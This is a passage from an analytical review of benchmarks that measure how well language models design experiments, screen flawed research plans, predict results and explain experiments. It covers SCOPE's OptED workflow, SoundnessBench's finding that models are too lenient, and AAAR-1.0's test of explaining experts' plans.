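Liu and colleagues ran every model a second time with web search, since a model that doesn't know which datasets a field uses could presumably look them up. The models were not allowed to search for the original paper. The total score did not change significantly for five of the seven models. GPT-5.2's total score fell from 18.22 to 16.77. Its scores for choosing datasets, baselines and metrics each rose by 0.14 to 0.21 points, but its scores for the three kinds of experiment fell by 0.48 to 0.82. The share of DeepSeek-V3.2's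 plans with a fatal flaw rose from 7.7% to 14.0%.

Liu and colleagues think the problem is how the models used what they found. A model that searches while it plans keeps switching between reading about datasets and reasoning about the claim, and the search results crowd out the reasoning. Results from the specialised research tools partly support this explanation. Grok DeepSearch, which searches in several steps and filters the results, scored 15.39, compared with 12.55 for Grok-4 alone.

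Their remedy is a workflow called OptED, which splits the job into three stages:

1. Configuration: the model decides whether the study needs a new dataset, recalls the datasets and baselines it already knows, searches for others, and accepts or rejects each candidate with a reason.
2. Protocol: starting with a fresh context and the chosen resources, the model designs the main experiment, the ablations and the analyses.
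3. Reporting: the model assembles the final plan.

In the first two stages, the model works in rounds, up to 70 in the first stage and 50 in the second. In each round it reasons, uses one tool and reads the result. The tools search for papers and edit a stored record of the plan. The model also gets written rules, such as changing only one thing at a time in an ablation, and a checklist to go through before it moves on.

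Liu and colleagues added these features one by one, so it is possible to see what each contributed to GPT-5.2's score.

| GPT-5.2 with | Choice of experiments (of 15) | Datasets, baselines, metrics (of 15) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 11.4 | 6.8 | 18.22 |
| Search | 9.5 | 7.3 | 16.77 |
| Search in separate stages | 10.8 | 7.7 | 18.51 |
| Separate stages and small steps | 12.3 | 8.0 | 20.31 |
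| Full OptED, with written rules | 12.4 | 8.0 | 20.47 |

Separating the stages reversed the drop caused by search, but the resulting score of 18.51 was barely above the score without search. Working in small steps added another 1.8 points. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did better with OptED than with plain search. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, 4.22 points, and the share of its plans with a fatal flaw fell from 14.0% to 2.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19.68, only about a point more than it scored without search.

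The experiment doesn't control for the amount of computation. OptED lets a model take up to 120 rounds over a plan that the other versions write in one go, so extra computation may explain much of the gain from small steps. Liu and colleagues could have checked this by letting GPT-5.2 write many plans without OptED, using the same total computation, and choose the best. The question-answering example lacks the same control, and a model reviewing the plan for this experiment might well have caught the omission.

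OptED's written rules closely resemble the judge's scoring rules, so they may raise scores without improving the plans. Both say, for example, that ablations should isolate one variable and that analyses should add something to the main results. But removing the rules lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.16 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by only 0.7, so they can't account for most of the improvement. It is harder to rule out that the stored record inflates scores. OptED uses it to make the model document every dataset and experiment in detail, and a judge might reward the added detail even if the underlying plan were no better.

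OptED did not close the gap between the two halves of the score. With it, GPT-5.2 scored only 1.3 points higher on datasets, baselines and metrics than it did without search. Either the right datasets are hard to identify even with a careful search, or the papers' choices were partly arbitrary and no search could have predicted them.

### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-5.2 scored every plan in SCOPE, including its own. This is a flaw because a model may favour plans that resemble what it would have written, but the results suggest that it did limited harm. Without search, GPT-5.2 scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans above its own, and with OptED, DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most. A modest bias could still have decided the order of the top two models, which are only 0.4 points apart, but it is less likely to explain GPT-5.2's 2.6-point lead over Kimi-K2. A second judge from another company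 could rescore the plans at little cost.

To test whether the judge recognises a good plan, Liu and colleagues had a human expert score plans for 60 of the tasks and compared those scores with the judge's using quadratic weighted kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones. The values ranged from 0.73 for baselines to 0.80 for ablations, which is good agreement.

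The researchers revised the scoring rules and the judge's instructions until the judge's scores agreed well enough with the human scores. They don't describe a final check on new tasks, so agreement on new plans is probably lower. Each plan also had only one human score, so we can't tell how closely two experts would have agreed.

The check also provides little evidence about how accurately the judge scores very good plans, because both the human and the judge rarely gave a 5 on those 60 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 4.62 for its supplementary analyses, so the judge must have given it a 5 on at least 62% of the papers (assuming whole-number scores). This means the judge rated Claude's analyses above the published ones most of the time. Those ratings may be right, since models can easily list many sensible analyses and authors have limited space and time. But a judge biased toward long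 lists would give the same scores.

Liu and colleagues mention two benchmarks, AbGen and AblationBench, that cover only the ablations in a plan. AbGen gives a model the context of a paper on language processing and names one module, and the model must design a detailed ablation for it. Experts rate the designs for importance, soundness and faithfulness to the paper. When AbGen's developers compared these ratings with those of automated judges, they found large discrepancies and concluded that the automated scores were unreliable for this task. In SCOPE, by contrast, ablations had the highest agreement of all. The difference may come from SCOPE's tuned scoring rules, or from its judge having the published ablations to compare with. In either case, good agreement on one benchmark does not guarantee that a judge will work on another.

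AblationBench also uses a model judge, but it measures precision and recall over a limited number of proposals. The limit is a sensible way to handle padding, because a planner that can submit only a few ablations has to prioritize.

### Is a departure from the published plan an error?

One side of this dispute can point out that experienced researchers designed the published experiments, reviewers accepted them, and in AAAR-1.0 two more experts agreed on which ones were central. On this view, if a model leaves out most of them, the simplest explanation is that it doesn't understand what evidence would support the claim.

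A published list of experiments is arguably not a plan, because researchers often add experiments that reviewers request, drop unproductive ones and choose their analyses after seeing the first results. The model has to predict that list before any results exist. Some of the experts' experiments may be impossible to foresee, and omitting those isn't a mistake.

Many claims also have several valid tests, so two good researchers planning the same study independently would list different experiments. Neither Lou and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much such lists differ. In AAAR-1.0, the second expert checked the first one's summary of the paper but did not write a separate plan. The lack of a comparison between experts' plans is the most important gap in the evidence. A recall of 42% would be close to expert level if one expert's plan typically contained half of another's experiments,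 but poor if it typically contained 90%. Ten experts planning 20 studies each, with two experts per study, would be enough for a rough answer.

It helps to judge a generated plan's additions to the expert's plan separately from its substitutions. An addition is usually harmless apart from the cost of running it, and it may be a control that the expert forgot, so low precision is weak evidence against a planner. A substitution may be better or worse than the expert's choice, and both human and automated scorers find it hard to tell which. In SCOPE, the human expert and the GPT-5.2 judge agreed least on baselines and datasets, and GPT-5.2 tended to be slightly stricter on both.

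An omission is more serious, because a plan that never tests one of the method's main parts cannot show that the part works. Low recall is the best evidence in either benchmark that models plan worse than experts, even if hindsight explains some of it. SCOPE suggests that newer models leave out less, since the best two came close to the published papers on the choice of experiments. But those models also received a much more detailed description of the method, and the judge gave credit for the right type of experiment, so the improvement isn't all due to better models.

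The sources measure some kinds of failure better than others. On AAAR-1.0, the average plan omitted at least 58% of the experts' experiments, and GPT-4o's average plan omitted 63%. About 78% of GPT-4o's proposals had no counterpart in the paper. In the first version of their study, Lou and colleagues described most of the closed models' ideas as trivial, but this was a general impression, not a count. The share of infeasible plans is harder to estimate because the students' three grades had no category for them. In SCOPE, between 1% and 13% of plans written without search had a fatal flaw. Breaking a stated limit, such as the available memory, counts as a fatal flaw, so no more than that share of plans did so. Being too expensive does not count if no limit was stated.

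Neither benchmark provides much evidence about whether the plans are sound, because nobody ran them. AAAR-1.0's reference plans have about 34 words for each experiment, which seldom leaves room for the number of test questions or the details of a fair comparison. SCOPE's plans are far more detailed, but its scoring rules do not require a power calculation either.

Both benchmarks are also open to leakage, which occurs when a test's answers are in a model's training data. The papers in AAAR-1.0 came out before the models did, and Lou and colleagues accept that the results may be an upper bound for some models. SCOPE's papers are newer, but Liu and colleagues chose those with the most popular code, which are the most likely to be in the training data. They told the models not to use any knowledge of the original experiments, but a model may be unable to comply because it can't reliably distinguish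 recalled information from its own inferences.

Leakage raises scores, so it cannot explain why the scores were low. If the models had remembered the papers well, they would have named the right datasets. Leakage will be a bigger problem for newer models. The models tested in SCOPE are about a year old, and their successors have probably trained on many of the 300 papers, along with the code and later articles that cite them. A current model could score much higher because it plans better or because it remembers more, and there is no way to tell which from a metric that rewards agreement with the published plan.

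## Whether a flawed plan can be recognised before it is run

AAAR-1.0 and SCOPE compare plans with published ones, but a planner that writes mostly bad plans could still be useful if the good ones were picked out before any were run, since reading a plan takes minutes and running it can take months. Another copy of the model that wrote the plans could do the selecting.

So far, language models are bad at recognising flawed plans. In a test from May 2026, twelve models approved most of the plans that expert reviewers had considered unsound. When told to be strict, they rejected most of the sound ones too. Experts who read the same plans did much better, but some weaknesses only show up when somebody carries out the plan.

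### 1,099 proposals without their results

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers give each paper a separate soundness score of up to 4. From 35,209 submissions, Ho and colleagues kept those whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was at most 2, and dropped the rest. After further checks, 641 sound and 458 unsound papers remained.

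Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a proposal with a hypothesis and a list of planned experiments, keeping close to the paper's wording but leaving out the results. Other models then split each proposal into single claims and checked whether the paper supported them. A proposal stayed in the set if at least 70% of its claims had support.

The reviewers had read whole papers, so a low score might reflect disappointing results or careless execution that the plan doesn't show. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

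### A lenient gate and a strict one

Each model read the hypothesis and the experiments, wrote a justification, and then rated the proposal "high" or "low". The standard prompt described a "low" proposal as one with, for example, no controls or a fundamental flaw. The strict prompt told the model to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous. The table shows four of the twelve models and the average of all twelve.

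| Model | Sound plans approved, standard prompt | Unsound plans approved, standard prompt | Sound plans approved, strict prompt | Unsound plans approved, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 91.8% | 74.0% | 36.2% | 19.9% |

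Ho and colleagues call the result with the standard prompt an optimism bias. The strict prompt mostly replaced it with the opposite error, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The share of sound plans a model approves minus the share of unsound plans it approves measures how well it tells the two apart. A perfect judge would score 100 points and a coin toss 0. The average model scored 18 with the standard prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the stricter wording changed how often the models approved plans but did not make them better at distinguishing sound plans from unsound ones.

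Suppose a laboratory uses a model as a gate and runs only the plans that it approves. If $\pi$ is the share of all plans that are sound, $s$ the share of sound plans that the gate approves and $u$ the share of unsound plans that it approves, then

$$\text{share of approved plans that are sound} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + u\,(1-\pi)}$$

If 300 of 1,000 plans are sound, the average model with the standard prompt would accept about 275 sound plans ($0.918 \times 300$) and 518 unsound ones ($0.740 \times 700$).

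| Gate | Sound plans passed | Unsound plans passed | Share of passed plans that are sound | Plans run per sound plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% | 3.3 |
| Average model, standard prompt | 275 | 518 | 35% | 2.9 |
| Average model, strict prompt | 109 | 139 | 44% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 224 | 248 | 47% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 199 | 195 | 51% | 2.0 |

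The standard gate hardly changes the pool of plans. The strict gate changes it more, but also rejects nearly two thirds of the sound plans. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on where the plans come from. A research group with ten carefully developed ideas can't accept losing six good ones, but a system that writes new plans for a few cents each can. That system would run about a third fewer experiments for each sound plan, though more than half of the experiments it ran would still be unsound.

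The last two rows somewhat overstate performance because a good model and prompt were chosen after the scores were known. All the rows probably also overstate it because the benchmark leaves out middling plans, which are common in practice and harder to judge.

Ho and colleagues also tried a rule based only on the length of a proposal. It approved 63.3% of the sound plans and 41.5% of the unsound ones, a difference of 22 percentage points, which is larger than the average model achieved with either prompt. The rule had a small advantage because they had set its cut-off using the same proposals. Even so, the comparison shows that the average model had little ability to tell sound plans from unsound ones.

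### Flaws that the models excused

Ho and colleagues tested whether models take the experiments into account at all by replacing the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from a different field. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions, so it can detect an experiment that has nothing to do with its hypothesis. Few human planners propose such experiments, though, and the flaws in real submissions are harder to see.

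One unsound paper, FreeLM, claimed that a small language model could handle many tasks without fine-tuning for each one. The plan was to compare it with much larger models, including GPT-3, that would see at most a few examples of each task. However, FreeLM's training data included training examples from those tasks. The ICLR reviewers objected to this unfair comparison.

A careful reader could have worked this out from the proposal. One of its later experiments removes four datasets from the training data to test the model on unseen tasks. Two of those datasets also appear in the main test, which implies that the main experiment tests the model on datasets it was trained on. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the later experiment as a rigorous test but missed this implication. GPT-5.4 raised doubts about fairness but said the proposal was closer to "high" than "low" and approved it.

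MUTUD trains a model on sound and video, but the model needs only one of them when it is used. The hypothesis includes a claim about efficiency, but the plan lists no measure of speed or memory. GPT-5.4 called the omission "important" and approved the plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the measurements might be implicitly covered.

Ho and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell how common the pattern is. But it is plausible, as they argue, that the models give too much credit for familiar datasets, baselines and ablations, and too little weight to the one gap that matters. Five good experiments can't make up for an unfair main comparison, so a plan's soundness isn't the average of its parts. SCOPE's rule that one fatal flaw sets a score to zero reflects this better. A gate could likewise prompt the model to check whether any single weakness would stop the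 plan from testing its hypothesis. Nobody has tested that prompt on these proposals, and the result might be another model that rejects everything.

Knowing which flaws models catch would also help. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, planted ordinary flaws in good papers on language processing. A person decided which flaws suited a paper, GPT-4o edited the text (for instance, by deleting an ablation or an important baseline), and a person checked that the planted flaw was now the most serious one of its kind. This produced 1,000 examples from 500 papers. Applying the same method to plans would test models on flaws that fall between the absurd mismatches that GPT-5.4 caught and the natural flaws that it let through.

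### Memory, model size and access to the literature

ICLR papers and their reviews are public, so the models may have seen them in training, although remembering a bad review should have made it easier to reject the plan. When Ho and colleagues checked for this using the 2026 submissions, which a subset of the models could not have seen, the models approved 77.5% of the unsound plans, compared with 73.9% on the full set. Masking the names of methods changed the approval rates by about one percentage point.

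Training models to be agreeable is another suspected cause of their leniency, but it did not explain the leniency of at least one model, Qwen3.5-35B. Ho and colleagues found that a version from before its training to follow instructions rejected 19.0% of the unsound plans, while the finished version rejected 19.2%.

Larger and newer models seem to be getting better at telling sound plans from unsound ones, though they still approve too many flawed plans. The 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 approved 72% of the sound plans and 69% of the unsound ones, a difference of 3 points. The difference grew to 12 points at 35 billion parameters and 17 at 122 billion. It was 4 points for GPT-4o and 39 for GPT-5.4, and newer models may well do better again. The benchmark paper also concludes that larger models are no cure, because the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 rejected fewer unsound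 plans than the 2-billion version (19.2% against 31.0%), but this comparison leaves out how often each model approved sound plans.

Access to earlier papers did not help much. ScholarEval, a system that searches the literature and scores each method in a proposal from 0 to 10, gave almost everything at least 7. With a passing score of 8, it approved 73.3% of the sound plans and 65.7% of the unsound ones. At those rates, the gate calculation gives a pool of approved plans that is 32% sound, hardly better than with no gate. Xu and colleagues, however, found that literature search made models better at identifying the limitations of finished papers. The two results may be compatible, because a search can turn up a missing baseline without showing how much the omission matters.

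### How well people do on the same plans

Human reviewers also disagree, as the NeurIPS committees did, so the models may be failing because the outcomes they are asked to predict are largely random. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the best score people could reach on this task.

Disagreement among reviewers is less of a concern here than in peer review generally, because Ho and colleagues kept only papers on which the reviewers agreed. Under the strict prompt, the models rejected 61.3% of the sound papers that ICLR had selected for talks or other distinctions, compared with 63.8% of all sound papers, so the rejections weren't mainly cases where the models had found flaws that the reviewers missed.

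The published percentages for the 327 proposals also allow a rough comparison with human experts. They imply that the experts who saw only the plan agreed with the ICLR reviewers on about 260 proposals, or 80%. These experts approved 69 of the 119 plans that the reviewers considered sound and 17 of the 208 that the reviewers considered unsound.

| Judge, on the same 327 plans | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Difference |
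|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who saw only the plan | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 56% | 27% | 29 points |
| Average model, standard prompt | 84% | 65% | 18 points |
| Average model, strict prompt | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

GPT-5.4 and the experts approved almost the same share of sound plans, but GPT-5.4 approved more than three times as many unsound ones. If 30% of all plans were sound, about 75% of the plans approved by experts would be sound, compared with 47% of those approved by GPT-5.4.

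This comparison favours the experts in two ways. The reference labels are human opinions, and people from the same field may share tastes that have little to do with soundness. Some of the experts may also have recognised a paper and remembered what happened to it. Measuring how consistent the experts are would require a second expert on each plan. But the gap is large, and the experts had no more information than the models did, so the models' errors can't all come from the missing results.

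The models also do badly when measured against the experts' judgements. With the standard prompt, they approved 64.8% of the plans that the experts had called unsound.

However, the experts rejected 50 of the 119 plans that the reviewers had considered sound after reading the whole paper. Either the experts were too strict, or a paper can turn out to be sound in ways that its plan doesn't reveal. A laboratory that ran only the plans such experts approved would reject about four in ten good ones.

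### What reading a plan cannot reveal

A group at Stanford University measured how people's opinions of research ideas change after someone carries them out. The ideas came from an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025), which recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write ideas and to review them without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers judged the ideas from a model-based agent to be more novel than the experts' ideas. According to *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, each proposal contained a motivation, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan, and the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was less convincing when it evaluated proposals than when it wrote them.

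In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) gave 43 researchers one idea each, chosen at random within their preferred topics. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a four-page paper at the end. Then 58 reviewers, who again did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

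| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, before execution | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Human ideas, after execution | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Model ideas, before execution | 5.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Model ideas, after execution | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four measures and finished behind. Their scores fell further than those of the human ideas, and the difference is statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant if each project counts once. If each review counts separately, the lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, but four reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence.

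Scores given before execution also barely predicted which ideas did well. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlations could be moderately positive or negative.

This result is partly about ideas rather than plans, since a sound plan can show that a method doesn't work. Many reviewers of the original ideas had assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments worked out, and that this was "pretty hard to predict".

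But the reviewers also noticed faults in the experiments that the first group had missed, although these were visible in the proposals or could have been inferred from them. They complained about missing baselines, unusual metrics and high computing costs. Even after the researchers had repaired the plans, the reviewers gave the model's projects an average of 4.7 for soundness, compared with 5.4 for the human ones. The researchers had changed the metrics 13 times across the model's 24 ideas and 5 times across the 19 human ideas. The researcher who carried out one of the model's ideas reported that the dataset it relied on did not exist.

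The model also tended to propose more work than people could finish in three months. Six of its ideas called for people to rate the outputs, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. Reviewers had been excited by one idea's plan for ratings from native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for lacking them. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six ideas, and the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

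Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and all the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, so the size of the drop may not generalise to current models or other fields. The low correlations for human ideas cast more doubt on whether reviewers can reliably screen out flawed plans before they are run, since they come from experts judging other experts' work.

When reading a plan can't show whether it will work, researchers can run the experiment if it requires few resources. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automatically implements a model's ideas for training language models and measures whether they help. Within ten rounds of search, the system found methods that clearly beat standard baselines. Training the model on the results worked less well because it converged on simple, low-risk ideas, which raised the average result but not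 the best one.

### Predicting the result

Researchers who could reliably predict results would need to run fewer experiments. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether language models can make such predictions, using 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers. The papers all appeared after March 2025, later than the models' training data, and the models had no web access. Each question described an experiment, and the models had to predict its outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a short answer or a number.

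Fifteen models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and experts who worked in the relevant subfield got about 20%. Scale Labs, which publishes the results by model, ranks Gemini 3 Pro first, at 25.3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 second, at 23.1%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10%, so neither the models nor the experts did well.

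If everyone could predict an experiment's result, its expected information gain would be close to zero and there would be little reason to run it, so low accuracy in predicting results is not a failure of planning. A planner mainly needs to know which results are predictable, and the experts were far better at this than the models. Both rated how feasible it was to answer each question without doing the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% whatever rating they gave, and it did not rise reliably with their stated confidence either.

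The group with 80% accuracy can contain at most a fifth of the answers, because overall accuracy was 20% and accuracy in every other group was at least 5%. But the models also did better on the questions experts had rated as feasible, which suggests that the ratings reflect something real about the experiments. A laboratory could therefore have a person decide which experiments it can skip and use a model's predictions only for those.

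Background facts chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, but most models did worse with background notes they wrote themselves than with no notes. This suggests that a model may have trouble planning an experiment if it has to decide on its own which earlier findings are relevant.

### Judging the evidence

A planner also has to judge how strongly the results so far support a hypothesis to decide what to test next. In October 2026, Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested much newer models on this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* The hypotheses come from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. Each model is given up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that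 the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities had no better Brier scores than a forecast of 50% for every hypothesis. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true hypothesis, 0 for a false one), so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A model that gave every false hypothesis 10% and every true one 30% would rank them perfectly, but with equal numbers of each, it would also score $(0.1^2 + 0.7^2)/2 = 0.25$.

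Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly this problem, because their probabilities were mostly too low. Starting below 50% may be reasonable for a model with some knowledge of biology, since most drugs don't affect most genes and the benchmark is balanced only because its developers made it so. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities somewhat but made their rankings worse.

Models approve too many plans, but the probabilities they assign to hypotheses are too low, so they aren't optimistic about science in general. They can rank both plans and hypotheses to some extent but put the cut-off in the wrong place, which a developer can correct with enough labelled examples.

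A second fault, unrelated to the starting point, is that every model overreacted to new evidence, changing its probabilities more than the outcomes justified. The worst was the small model Qwen3-30B when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates were about eight times too large on a logarithmic scale, so a result that should have doubled the odds would have multiplied them by about 200. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. The agents in the shadow evaluations made the same kind of error when they dropped a hypothesis after one small experiment.

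Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of Qwen3-30B, called Ibis0, to give better probabilities. Two versions write their probability as text and were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs only a number and was trained to minimise cross-entropy, another measure that favours accurate probabilities. The classifier did best, with a Brier score of 0.177, and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, better than either of the much larger models.

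They also used Ibis0 to choose experiments. For each candidate, a second trained model generated possible outcomes, and Ibis0 estimated how much each would change its belief. The system then picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The first experiment chosen this way provided 0.155 bits of information, compared with at most 0.062 bits when a model picked one directly and 0.023 bits for a random choice.

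That comparison slightly favours Ibis0, because a version of Ibis0 also measured the information. A fairer measure is the probability assigned to the correct answer as the results came in, and by that measure the method was only slightly better than asking Opus 5 directly. When Ibis0 had to name an experiment without the calculation, it chose no better than the other models, so the gain came from combining good probabilities with an explicit formula.

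The training did not carry over well to new subjects. When Igoe and colleagues left one of the three areas out of the training, the model's probabilities for that area were still on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. It kept 70% of its performance on the drug data but only 26% on the genetic variants. A laboratory that wanted such a model would probably have to train it on results from its own field, which is hardest where experiments are slow and few.

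## How errors in a plan carry into the explanation

If reviewers miss a flaw in a plan, somebody runs the experiment and then has to explain the results. A careful explanation can still limit the damage by pointing out that the experiment could not answer the question, but one that assumes the plan was sound passes the error on to readers. AAAR-1.0 ran into this problem when it tested models on both designing and explaining experiments.

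### Explaining the experts' experiments

The experts who wrote AAAR-1.0's reference plans also gave a reason for each experiment, in about 27 words on average, and the models had to give reasons too. These reasons explain why to run the experiment, not how to interpret its results.

Lou and colleagues asked every model to explain the experts' experiments instead of its own plan. They report that errors in a model's own plan would carry over into its explanations and make them worse for most models. A correct plan that researchers give to a model is called an oracle plan, and it lets them test a later step without the model's own planning errors.

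Lou and colleagues described the effect and designed their evaluation to avoid it, but they did not publish a figure for its size. Their main score would have needed changes to measure the effect, because the score compares the model's first reason with the experts' first reason, the second with the second, and so on. This only works if both lists explain the same experiments.

The table shows how well five models from 2024 explained the oracle plans. The similarity scores measure how closely the wording of each reason matches the experts', using the same small language model as AAAR-1.0's first design metric.

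| Model | Similarity, one experiment at a time | Similarity, whole plan shown | Explanations that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 58.55 | 61.58 | 76.14% |
| GPT-4o | 54.79 | 58.54 | 69.72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.03 | 59.11 | 61.46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.87 | 57.48 | 55.07% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 50.05 | 49.36 | 22.93% |

The similarity scores understate the differences between the models. Repeating an experiment's description as the reason for it scored 40.32, and only 8.5 points separate Llama from o1-preview. However, human annotators accepted more than three times as many explanations from o1-preview as from Llama. Five annotators divided 20 papers among themselves and did not know which model had written each explanation. Their ranking of the models matches the first column, but in the second column Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than GPT-4o.

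Closed models wrote better explanations when they saw the whole plan, with gains of 1.9 to 6.1 points. That makes sense, because the reason for one experiment often depends on another. In the question-answering example, a model can explain why the old method should get three model calls only if it has the information that the new method makes three. However, a model that uses the rest of the plan will also carry any mistakes in the plan into its explanation.

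The models made much less use of the paper than of the experiments they were given. When Lou and colleagues varied the amount of text the models saw from about 100 to 10,000 tokens, the explanations hardly changed. The researchers had hoped that the models would explain an experiment by understanding the research, as an expert does, but concluded that the models relied on the given experiments alone.

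Noticing that an experiment is unnecessary, or that a control is missing, requires comparing the plan with the claim in the paper. A model that relies only on the plan can miss these errors, because it can nearly always find a reason to run the experiment. For example, if the plan proposes visualising a language model's internal activity, the model writing the explanation can say that this will reveal how rewriting changes the way the system represents a question. That sounds sensible, but the experiment doesn't test whether the new method is more accurate.

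The instructions also told the model to imagine that it had created the list and to explain why it had suggested the experiments, with no option to say that one of them was a bad idea. Annotators then judged whether each explanation was acceptable for its experiment. The 76% acceptance rate therefore measures how well o1-preview justifies worthwhile experiments. A model that scores well on this test could defend a useless experiment just as fluently.

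### Measuring the cost of a faulty plan

The missing figure is what might be called the propagation cost:

$$C = Q(\text{oracle plan}) - Q(\text{own plan})$$

Here $Q$ is the quality of the model's explanation on a fixed scale. If graders accept 75% of a model's explanations when it works from an oracle plan and 50% when it works from its own, the drop in quality is 25 points. A drop of zero would mean that the model explains equally well whether or not its plan is good.

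For motivations, the experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Experts write reference plans for papers that appeared after the model's training.
2. The model writes its own plan from the same text.
3. In separate sessions, the model explains both plans. The instructions are identical and allow it to say that an experiment doesn't test the claim or that one is missing.
4. Graders read the claim and both explanations without knowing which plan is the model's. They score how accurately each explanation tells a reader what evidence the claim needs.

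The last step differs most from AAAR-1.0, whose annotators took the experiment as given. A model might explain its own plan badly because the plan is bad or because the model tends not to criticise its own work, so having it also explain another model's plan would help separate these causes. If the difference between the two scores varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 40 points, 100 papers would be enough to detect an average drop of about 11 points with 80% power.

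Measuring how much errors in a plan harm interpretations would be more expensive, since somebody would have to run both plans. It would also be more useful, because a bad interpretation can put a false finding into the literature, while a bad motivation can at worst justify a wasted experiment.

Until someone runs such a test, the AAAR-1.0 scores allow only a rough illustration. On average, o1-preview's own plans contained 38.59% of the experts' experiments, and people accepted 76.14% of its explanations of oracle experiments. Multiplying these rates suggests that if o1-preview explained its own plans, about 29 of every 100 experiments in the experts' plans would appear with an acceptable explanation, compared with 76 if it had the oracle plan.

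This calculation assumes that the acceptance rate from 20 papers applies to all 100, and that o1-preview explains the experiments it thought of no better than the ones it missed. It probably explains the ones it thought of better. But even if people accepted all of those explanations, the figure would rise only to 39%, because most of the loss comes from experiments missing from the plan. The calculation also ignores the model's extra proposals, some of which may be good and well justified. The figure is a better estimate of how much a reader would never hear about than of how much the model's reasoning deteriorates.

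### A correct analysis of too few questions

The question-answering example shows how an explanation can be wrong even if every step after planning is correct. Suppose the new method really is five points better, but the plan specifies 100 questions per system instead of 1,250. As the power calculation showed, the experiment will find no significant difference about 88% of the time, even though the programs work, the scores are accurate and the p-value is right.

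The team then asks a model to explain why rewriting and checking don't help, a failure that never happened. The model gives the reasonable explanation that the questions were already clear and that the encyclopedia passages left few errors for the checking step to catch.

The result is in fact almost no evidence against the method. Suppose the team initially considered a gain of five points and a gain of zero equally likely. A non-significant result has a probability of 88% if the gain is real and 95% if there is none, so

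$$P(\text{real gain} \mid \text{no significant difference}) = \frac{0.88}{0.88 + 0.95} \approx 0.48$$

The team's confidence should therefore fall from 50% to 48%. With 1,250 questions per system, the chance of a non-significant result would have been only 20% if the gain were real, so confidence should have fallen to 17%.

A test of an experiment's motivation, like the one in AAAR-1.0, would miss this flaw because the reason for comparing the two methods is just as good with 100 questions as with 1,250.

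### Omitted, irrelevant and invalid experiments

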